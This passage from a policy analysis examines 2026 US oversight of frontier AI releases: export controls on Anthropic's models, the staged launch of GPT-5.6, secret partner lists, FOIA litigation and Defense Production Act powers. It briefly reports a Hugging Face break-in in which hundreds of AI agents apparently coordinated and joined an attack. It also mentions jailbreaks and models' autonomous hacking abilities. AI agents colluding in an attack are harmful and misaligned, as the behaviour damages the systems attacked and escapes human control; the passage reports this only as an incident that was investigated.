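Anthropic complied and negotiated, while a customer brought the legal challenge. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington, DC, on 23 June. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to building and running its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the directive and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported.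 Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute, and invoked the protection for informational materials.

Commerce withdrew the controls seven days after Legion filed. No ruling in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* has been reported, so whether a prompt can be an export remains an open question. Courts usually dismiss a case once no order remains to cancel. They can make an exception when the government might repeat the conduct, and Legion could point out that Commerce can send another letter. But a company that wants a ruling on controls this brief has to move very fast, and the government can usually undercut the case by withdrawing them.

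### Is the order licensing in practice?

Critics with different politics argue that the voluntary process under Executive Order 14409 is really a licensing system. Dean Ball, who briefly worked in the Trump administration, made this argument when Trump signed the order. In *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 26 June 2026), he wrote that events had proved him right. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress calls the process "voluntary" in name only. Adam Thierer made the same point in his remark about the fiction of voluntarism, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in June that no leading developer would dare to stay out.

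They argue that a developer has to treat any request from officials as an instruction, because the government has shown it can take a leading model offline within hours. They do not claim that the order's text requires a licence, but they say officials can therefore decide when a model comes out and who gets it first without a law that gives them this power. Conner concedes that no single step creates a licensing system, but argues that the steps add up to one.

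Several events suggest that export controls gave the government's request force. Two weeks after Commerce acted against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. When Commerce lifted the controls, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Even after the licence requirement ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could have Mythos 5.

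Officially, releases need no approval. Clause 3(c) of the order disclaims any licensing requirement, and Anthropic released Fable without a licence. Commerce stepped in only after another company had reported a specific weakness, and the episode lasted only 18 days, which makes it look more like a product recall than a licensing decision. Conner accepts in the article that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

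The comparison with a recall fits the start of the episode but not the end, because a manufacturer recalling a faulty car usually knows what it has to fix. Ball's sharpest complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission. The House members had to ask Commerce what its criteria were and who would make the decision. Rasser (2026) similarly argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no standard way to evaluate such risks and no proportionate remedies. It could, for example, have given Anthropic a few days to block the reported technique before requiring a licence.

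For those 18 days, the two models were subject to licensing in the ordinary legal sense, at least for foreign users. Americans also lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. But the letter applied to only one company, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. That counts against calling this a general licensing system. It also makes the decision look arbitrary, especially if GPT-5.5 could do everything described in Amazon's report.

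Some critics suspected that the export controls reflected a grudge against Anthropic. Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought limits on their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the export controls. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Ball couldn't tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or was just extremely hawkish. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself by describing its product as a munition "in every press release".

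Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to stop a release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for this power days before the letter arrived, provided that it relied on outside assessment and included safeguards against political favouritism. The company's complaint on 12 June was about the process, which it wanted Congress to set by statute.

The case is weaker evidence about what happens when a developer refuses early access. By the government's account, Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw a model that was already public, and an order followed. The request in Executive Order 14409 is for access before release, and Anthropic had already let government testers try Fable's safeguards. Other developers could still reasonably conclude that refusing officials is risky. A better test would be a case in which a developer declined to share a covered model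 and released it anyway, and Commerce had no reported jailbreak as a separate reason to act.

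## Who gets a model first and who approves its release

Executive Order 14409 gives officials no power to block or delay a model's release. Once the government's review period ends, the developer can release the model whatever the testers found. The developer and the government are meant to decide together only who gets the model next. In the Federal Register text, developers can "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". This step is optional too, so a developer can pick its own partners instead.

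The order has no procedure for resolving disagreements over partners. If a developer proposed 50 organisations and officials objected to five, the developer could still give the model to all 50 unless another law prohibited it. The order also sets no criteria for partners beyond its two aims, secure innovation and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. Organisations have no way to apply for a place or challenge their exclusion.

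### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI and the government had to work this out before the August framework existed. OpenAI said in the first week of June that it would comply with the order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). It let officials preview what GPT-5.6 could do, and a source told Axios that this cooperation began before Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on 12 June. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*.

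Two White House offices, one led by the National Cyber Director and the other by the president's science adviser, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Section 3 of the order gives both officials only a consulting role, so the government was improvising.

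Officials stepped in because of GPT-5.6 Sol's "Mythos-like" ability, and the published scores support that description. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Sol scored 73.5% and Mythos Preview 74.2% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also reported that, in UK AISI's tests, Sol finished the cyber range "The Last Ones" in seven of ten attempts, one more than the newer version of Mythos Preview.

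But the restricted launch also covered Luna, the cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family, which scored 33.2% on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5, already on public sale, had scored 47.9%, so holding Luna back probably did little to keep hacking ability from attackers. Officials may have asked for limits on the whole family, or OpenAI may have wanted to launch the three models together.

The limited preview began on 26 June. OpenAI explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting, at the government's request, with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Other accounts described something closer to needing officials' consent than just informing them. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relayed a report that the administration would approve customers case by case, and added that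 the eligibility criteria were unclear.

In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman announced the limited preview as "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. In a memo to staff, he called the arrangement "not our preferred long term model". The company objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad.

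OpenAI agreed anyway because it considered the preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". If OpenAI had felt free to launch at once, that would have been faster, so it evidently expected that refusing would delay the release more than the preview would. It did not explain what it thought the government would do. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

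During the preview, CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and late that night OpenAI announced that the models would come out on Thursday. A White House official disputed the source's account in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began and roughly when Altman had hoped.

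The official was right about the law, since the order gives nobody the power to grant permission. In the Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner claims that the episode formalised government approval. That goes too far, because the claim relies on one unnamed source's account of a "green light". But the official's remark about the scope of releases is hard to reconcile with what happened, since OpenAI had chosen a scope and changed it when the government asked.

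The effect of the 13 days is harder to judge. Four private testing organisations began looking for jailbreaks on 3 June and continued for more than a month. If OpenAI had launched broadly on 26 June, at least the last week of that work would have come after release. OpenAI also used the preview to strengthen safeguards with its partners.

It is unclear what the government's own tests contribute. OpenAI's April report on GPT-5.5 had a section on CAISI's evaluation of the model's hacking ability. The hacking chapter of the GPT-5.6 report includes results from UK AISI and the private firm Irregular but none from CAISI, although CAISI had just tested the model for part of the preview.

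### Who chooses the partners

On 17 July, eight days after the launch, CNBC reported that officials had turned from access to one model to the companies' partner lists in general, but accounts of its report differ. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partners in their respective security programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. Daybreak gives vetted organisations fuller use of the hacking capabilities of OpenAI's models. Quartz (2026) wrote more cautiously that the administration was "moving to take control" of these decisions, and that a new programme called Gold Eagle would create a central body with authority to choose partners.

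It is uncertain whether officials were already using this power or only planning to. CNBC relied on people familiar with the matter, and the White House said participation was voluntary. Officials had approved partners before. In late June, Lutnick decided which organisations could use Mythos 5, but he did so under export controls that ended on 30 June. After that date, neither Executive Order 14409 nor any other published rule gave officials a veto over a company's list, so a developer that submitted its list for approval in July was responding to a request.

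Quartz called Gold Eagle a clearinghouse programme, which suggests a link to the "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in section 2(d) of the order. That section gave the Treasury 30 days, until 2 July, to form a body that would work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find and fix software flaws. The section does not cover who may use a model, so if Gold Eagle is the same body, officials have given it a second job that the order does not mention.

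The clearinghouse's original job is to coordinate partners' searches for software flaws. If 40 partners with early access to a model all scan the same popular web server and each finds the same 30 flaws, the server's maintainers get 1,200 reports about 30 problems, while less popular software goes unchecked. The clearinghouse is supposed to prevent this by dividing up the scanning. It also checks that reported flaws are real, decides which ones need fixing first, and coordinates the distribution of patches.

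Participation is voluntary, so a company that finds a flaw does not have to report it to the clearinghouse. Some may hesitate because a central list of unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to a thief. The Treasury must also consult the NSA, which defends American networks but spies on foreign ones, and the order has no rule against using a flaw for spying before the software's maintainers have fixed it. So a foreign software company might prefer to hear about its flaws directly from whoever found them.

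### Later launches

On 21 July, Google said it had made its next cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, available to the government before release (Forlini, 2026, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). This followed the order's basic idea, with no visible dispute. Forlini did not report how long officials had the model or whether they asked for changes.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September, does not mention early access for the US government, and neither does the safety overview OpenAI published on release day. *Path to Astra* presents the delays and limits as OpenAI's own decisions under its safety policy. Government involvement should have been easiest to see with this model because it was the first that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown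 flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Officials may well have had access to Astra before its release, even though the two announcements don't mention it. OpenAI had a testing agreement with CAISI, had promised to comply with the order, and had attended the August briefing on the framework. Early access may have become too ordinary to mention, or the company may have preferred not to discuss it after the argument over GPT-5.6.

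The launch was much like the previous one. Organisations in the Daybreak programme got Astra first, and paying customers were due to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses came first so that they could deal with vulnerabilities. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to add more defenders later.

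Anthropic had divided its users in a similar way two days earlier. It launched Fable 5.1 for everyone and Mythos 5.1 for organisations it had picked, as described in *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), and released new versions of both in November. The company's June promise of expanded early access for government partners could cover these releases, and Google DeepMind's May agreement with CAISI could cover Gemini 4. These arrangements make early access plausible, but they are not evidence that officials had a particular model for a particular number of days, or that testing changed it.

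By autumn, as far as the public could see, developers routinely staged their own releases. Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their models' strongest hacking abilities for vetted users, and argues that each company decided this independently. That is true of Anthropic, which restricted Mythos Preview in April, before there was an order, but less clearly true of OpenAI, which had wanted an open launch in June and then staged its next major release without any public request. OpenAI may have learned what officials would want, though Astra was also more dangerous.

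### What staging achieves and what it costs

Defenders benefit from a staged release if they can find and patch flaws before attackers get the same model. Thirteen days is very short for this. If a partner found a flaw on the third day and the software's maintainers needed ten days to write a patch, the patch would come out on the day of the public launch, and attackers would have the model before most users had installed the patch.

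A short preview is better suited to other purposes. OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards blocked misuse without hindering legitimate work, and it can learn a lot about that from two weeks of real use. According to TechSpot, the administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals or hostile governments had the model.

OpenAI's main argument against restricting GPT-5.6 was that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. If so, keeping it from the public hurts defenders more than attackers. OpenAI added that attackers can use other models in the meantime, including increasingly capable open ones. The company had a commercial interest in a broad launch, but UK AISI's finding that open-weight models trailed closed ones by only four to seven months supports its point about attackers' alternatives.

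The same argument is much weaker for Astra. In expert-led tests, Astra built a complete attack on a hardened browser. Opening a single file triggered the attack, which escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. Attackers gain more from public access to a model that can do this, and a head start for defenders is worth more. Whether a staged release makes sense therefore depends on what the model can do, which government testers could help establish before launch.

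The most direct drawback is unequal access, because a company on the partner list can fix its systems and develop products before a competitor that was left off. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the public and much of the industry still did not know in August who the trusted partners were. This secrecy makes political favouritism harder to detect. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

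Some of this inequality continues after the preview ends. Futurum warns business customers that the best product they can buy is, by design, less capable than the laboratories know their models can be. Small organisations may fall further behind. A large bank can show that it has a security team able to use a dangerous model responsibly, while a rural hospital may have no such team, even though it needs the help more. Section 2 of the order tells officials to help such hospitals get access where appropriate, but a hospital would also need staff who could act on what the model found.

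UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, but its access did not help British banks or hospitals that wanted to use the model for defence. Allied governments and foreign companies have to plan around decisions made in Washington, which can change within weeks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts safety and governance worldwide.

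It may also undercut the administration's own trade policy. Kerry (2026) points out in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that the government had been promoting exports of American AI when it barred foreigners from Fable and Mythos. Other countries were already frustrated with American technology companies and keen to build their own AI industries. Both pieces responded to the export controls, which were far harsher than a two-week preview. But a customer abroad has reason to worry about either, and can avoid both by choosing an open-weight model, including a Chinese one.

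### A request about research

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The request concerned what the companies' researchers could study, not the release of a model.

In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but the statement did not announce a pause.

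Executive Order 14409 does not cover such a request, since section 3 is about access to models, not what researchers may study. If the report is accurate, the NSA was relying only on informal influence. The companies' restrictions partly match what the NSA reportedly wanted, but the companies had good reasons to keep such findings secret without being asked.

The case for delay resembles the case for staged release, except that defenders need much longer. A maintainer can often patch an ordinary flaw within weeks, but replacing a weak form of encryption means changing every system that uses it, which can take years. Attackers can also store encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption.

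The NSA's request is harder to judge because the agency both protects American networks and intercepts foreign communications. Secrecy gives it time to protect those networks, but it also helps the agency intercept communications if few others know how to break the encryption. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume the discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. A pause by two American companies would not stop researchers elsewhere from finding the same weaknesses, and could leave defenders knowing less about which systems to replace first.

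## Unpublished rules and outside oversight

Few people outside the government have read the seven-page August framework. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had met the deadline for the framework. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official said that some things might be unclassified but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials went through the framework with selected companies the next day, and a source told Nolan that only a handful were in the room.

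### The request for the documents

The advocacy group Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the government still declined to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

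The refusal came on 30 October in a letter with an index that described each record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the agencies found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld them all in full. Marcus counted 132 pages, but the two totals may cover different documents.

The index dates the framework to 31 July. The government cited only one record for the legal authority behind the process, a draft of the executive order from 24 May, three days after Trump called off the signing. The other 28 records are messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials apparently kept clearing partners long after the export controls on Anthropic ended. The index is better evidence than the unnamed sources behind the July reports,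 but it doesn't show that any company had to ask for clearance.

By early December, no court ruling on the refusal had been reported, and the White House had not published the framework. Most of what the public knows about its contents still comes from people who attended briefings.

### What has a reason to be secret

The government claimed in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also relied on a 2015 law that protects information about cyber threats, on the privacy of companies' customer lists, and on the confidentiality of advice given to the president or shared between government lawyers.

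There is a good case for keeping some of the rules secret. Secrecy keeps test answers out of training data and makes it harder for a developer to aim just below the threshold. The framework is also supposed to set security rules for the government's access to models, and publishing them could show a thief where the models are and who can log in. A foreign intelligence service could use the list of partners to look for the organisation with the weakest defences. Companies also take part voluntarily, and they may share less if they expect officials to publish it.

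Critics accept part of this argument. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the September coalition of advocacy groups conceded that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions of the framework. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks only for the procedures, the terms and the participants, not for the classified benchmark or threshold. The table separates these parts of the process by what an adversary or a developer could learn from them.

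| Part of the process | What publication could give away |
|---|---|
| Test tasks | Answers that developers could train on |
| Exact threshold | How far to lower a score to avoid designation |
| Storage and access rules | Ways to steal a model |
| Names of trusted partners | Targets for theft, and confidential customers |
| Who decides | Little, since the order already names the NSA director |
| Deadlines | Little, since the 30-day limit is already public |
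| Grounds for objecting to a model or partner | Little, if officials state them in general terms |
| How to appeal | Nothing obvious |

The partner list is the hardest item to judge. Officials could publish the selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry without naming individual partners such as hospitals. Keeping the threshold secret is also debatable, because the European Union publishes its criteria, as the law firm Cooley points out in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). But the EU's main criterion is training compute, which is harder to fake than a poor test score.

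Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that the GPT-5.6 launch left it unclear when the review period starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when time runs out. It proposes a maximum period, after which the developer can release the model by default. The order already gives developers that right, but a published rule would make it easier to use when an official asks for another week.

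The legal grounds for withholding the whole framework look weaker than those for withholding parts of it. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and in August a White House official defended keeping even unclassified material private. Officials may have classified the framework since then, or it may contain some classified passages. The law on cyber threats fits a company's report of a software flaw better than a set of government procedures. Courts generally don't let agencies withhold rules they have adopted by treating them as advice, though the privilege for the president's own communications is broader. Agencies must release any part they can reasonably separate from the secret parts, and the government maintains that the framework has no such part. That claim is harder to support if any of the seven pages sets a deadline or names the official in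 charge.

### Developers who haven't read the rules

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Politico. They asked the government not to interfere with A/B testing (comparing two versions of a model) during development. The White House agreed, according to Campus Technology. The request may have been sensible, but other developers had no visible chance to make their own.

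Smaller and open-source companies were also mostly left out of the August preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The coalition, more than 25 groups from the left and right, argues that this secrecy entrenches the largest developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which led the coalition with the Center for Democracy and Technology, had criticized the secrecy more generally in August: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

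A small company that needs investors to pay for training a closed model can ask officials whether the model will be covered, but it can't tell investors how long the answer will take or what a review will involve. Its largest competitors have read the rules and helped to edit them. On the day Trump signed the order, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised it for rejecting licensing but warned of a bottleneck that "only the best-capitalized incumbents can navigate" (*White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, 2026).

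The administration can reasonably reply that the reviews fall mainly on the largest developers, which bear the delay and the risk of leaks, while most small companies have no models that would count as state of the art. A White House official also told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that commented on the draft.

The framework exempts open-weight models, so their developers have even less to plan for. Some people told Nolan that the exemption could help companies trying to catch up. But companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, and some feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. Publishing the framework would solve the planning problem, but appearing to have passed a review would still have commercial value.

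Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) says California legislators were due to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. Safety researchers working on the failures behind the Hugging Face break-in also couldn't find out whether the government tests for those failures.

### Favours and punishments

In an article for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner imagines officials making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but excluding the Democratic National Committee. In another of his examples, the president holds back one company's model while allowing a competitor, perhaps one in which his family has invested, to release its own. Conner also thinks officials could secretly demand changes to a model's output as a condition of release.

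Some free-market critics have the same worry. Stout warned that a future administration could use the process to pressure developers over lawful content or draw them into surveillance. The James Madison Institute argues that officials who can hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions, including on speech. Adam Thierer expects the "behind-closed-doors" system to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's. Two Democratic senators, by contrast, asked in October about the industry's influence over the framework, as Gold reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

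These are mostly predictions. Nobody has shown that officials chose a partner or delayed a model for political reasons. But there is some evidence that the administration has improperly punished an AI company. On 28 August a federal judge ruled that the administration's actions against Anthropic, including the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation, were "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). That dispute wasn't about early access to models, but Anthropic is one of the few companies likely to have covered models, and it has good reason to fear being punished again.

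Secrecy makes such abuse hard to distinguish from ordinary caution. If officials reject a foreign bank as a partner, they may know of a security problem or dislike its owner. If the criteria were published, the developer could at least ask which one the bank failed to meet.

### An intelligence agency as judge

Because the NSA also spies on foreign networks, it may want to use the models it evaluates. This could give it a reason to prolong its early access or to keep quiet about a flaw it wants to exploit. There is no public evidence that it has done either, and the order limits its early access to 30 days.

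Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill to put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership, told Fortune that this oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". One argument for the current arrangement is that the NSA has expertise in real attacks and the facilities to run classified tests. The NSA also shares the work with other agencies, which reduces its influence but makes it harder for a developer to know who made a decision.

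Civilian control wouldn't be enough to make the process open. All four agencies that Protect Democracy sued are civilian: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export bureau. CAISI is also civilian, and the administration told it in June to stop publishing its assessments. An open process would also require the civilian agency to publish its procedures and explain its decisions. The NSA could then run the secret tests and pass its results to that agency, without choosing the partners or deciding how long a review lasts.

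### The remaining checks

Courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that had no basis in a statute, according to Just Security. A voluntary process gives them less to review. In August 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed several states' challenge to directives on postal ballots. It held, six to three, that the states couldn't sue because the disputed sections required and forbade nothing outside the executive branch (CyberScoop, *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules*, 2026). Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 also gives instructions only to officials, so a hospital left off a partner list might struggle to sue.

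Courts are more useful once officials act against a particular company, as the Anthropic ruling shows. In the records case, the judge can read the withheld pages in private and order the agencies to release parts of them. But the government took 84 days to answer the request, almost three review windows. In that time, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

Congress can hold hearings and demand documents, including classified ones. On 4 August Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats wrote to the White House about what they called its "unpredictable approach" to frontier AI. They asked for its current policy on limiting access to models (MLex, *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment*, 2026). They also wanted a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" backed by statute (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model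 Access Letter*, 2026). Gillibrand sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, so the administration could have briefed her without informing the public. But the five senators could not call a hearing because they were in the minority party.

Congress also has some leverage over Gold Eagle, which Protect Democracy identifies as the clearinghouse created under section 2(d) of the order. The programme relies on legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats, and those protections expire unless Congress renews them. An official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. In August the Senate voted to extend them only until 11 December. Lawmakers could insist on seeing the programme's terms before agreeing to a longer extension.

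Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can read classified records and report to Congress. The NSA, the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security each have one. An inspector general could check the access logs for any use of a model other than testing. But the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Cyber Director and the science office, has none. A president can also dismiss inspectors general, and Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025.

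Much of what the public knows about individual models comes from their developers. OpenAI announced the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 on the day the preview began. On 26 August, about six weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI published a 37-page report on what had gone wrong. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their own investigation. They used about 1,300 transcripts to work out how roughly 1,200 agents coordinated and some 700 joined the attack. Protect Democracy contrasts this openness with the government's silence about its own tests.

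Developers choose what to disclose, though, and OpenAI's announcements about GPT-6 Astra did not mention any early access for the US government. A developer could publish when officials had access to a model, what kind of access they had and any changes the developer made as a result, without revealing any test questions. It might be more reluctant to describe the framework, especially if officials have now classified it.

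## What a president can require without a new law

Executive Order 14409 asks developers for early access to their models, and a president could try to require it in a later order. Whether courts would uphold that requirement depends mainly on whether Congress has already given the president the power to impose it.

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three. Judges still use a scheme that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when it goes against Congress's will. Where Congress has done neither, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", and the result depends on the circumstances.

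Truman's case was weaker because Congress had provided other ways to take over property. One was a requisition power in the Defense Production Act of 1950, but the government's lawyers considered using it too slow. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending.

No law that presidents have used for AI so far mentions handing over an unreleased model. A compulsory order would have to rely on a more general statute, as President Joe Biden's order did in 2023.

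### Biden's reporting requirement

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (White House, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 cited the Defense Production Act and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of weights that performed very well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyber attacks and evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

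Companies had to report their training activities and how they protected them, who held the models' weights and how those weights were secured, and the results of tests for dangerous behaviour. Until NIST published guidance on testing, the results had to include any tests the company had done on biological weapons, software flaws, influence over real events and self-replication. These categories cover more dangers than the cyber benchmark in Trump's order.

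By default, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Owners of computing clusters that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and capacity. At that speed, a cluster would reach the model threshold in about 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, it would take 29 days, so officials could learn of a company's capacity from the cluster reports before a large training run began.

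Under the order, a company had to tell the Commerce Department how its model had performed, but it didn't have to let officials test the model or wait for their answer before releasing it.

Commerce said on social media that by 29 January 2024 it had begun requiring reports, according to the legal research institute LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. Companies would have had to file quarterly reports if they were training a model above the threshold or planned to do so within six months. They would also have had to answer the bureau's follow-up questions. The bureau had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

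Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry groups questioned whether Biden could use the Act this way, arguing that it was meant to increase production, not restrict it, and that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI considers both arguments legally dubious. Section 4.2 did not stop anyone from producing a model, and Congress has repeatedly widened the Act's definition of national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, pointed out that Biden's order also dealt with algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs, which have less to do with defence. But section 4.2 was mostly about security.

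A better objection is that the order departed from past practice. Commerce had mainly used the Act's power to collect information for one-off surveys of particular industries, and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994, while Biden wanted reports on an "ongoing basis". In 1992 President George H. W. Bush had objected even to peacetime surveys, saying they would intrude on Americans who own and work in businesses. No company sued over Biden's requirement, so no court decided whether it was lawful.

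### The Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4555) lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where this helps to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Wilfully refusing to provide it is a crime. A president who wanted to bring back compulsory reports would probably start with this power.

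Compulsory access is harder to justify. Section 705 also lets officials inspect a company's records, premises and property, so government lawyers could argue that a model is property and that testing it is an inspection. But the inspection would need a purpose under the Act. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, describe the section as a supporting provision, useful for finding weak points in supply chains, and conclude that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly anywhere in the Act. Officials might have a stronger case if they presented the test as a study of whether the armed forces could rely on the model. Even then, they could not use section 705 to delay a release.

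Title I of the Act is much stronger. It lets the president make a company accept a defence contract and perform it ahead of other work, and also "allocate materials, services, and facilities". In February 2026 Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the government can clearly require a company to fill its orders first for a product the company already sells. It is much less clear that the government can make a company supply a new product. Commerce's regulations normally let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied".

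An unreleased model falls between a new product and an existing one because the developer has built it but doesn't yet supply it to anyone. The government's claim would be stronger once the first outside partners had the model, but under Executive Order 14409 the review window is supposed to end before then.

Hegseth's threat did not lead to an order under the Act. The administration turned instead to the ban on Anthropic's products and the "supply chain risk" designation, according to a Lawfare podcast.

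A president might also try to block releases through the power to allocate resources. LawAI suggests that officials could reserve scarce chips for companies that met safety conditions, or order other companies to put different work first. It says this would use the Act more aggressively than ever before. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to Rozenshtein, although the Trump and Biden administrations used Title I's broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence before controlling its distribution in the civilian market. Advanced chips might meet this test, but a finished model is hard to call scarce because it can be copied at almost no cost.

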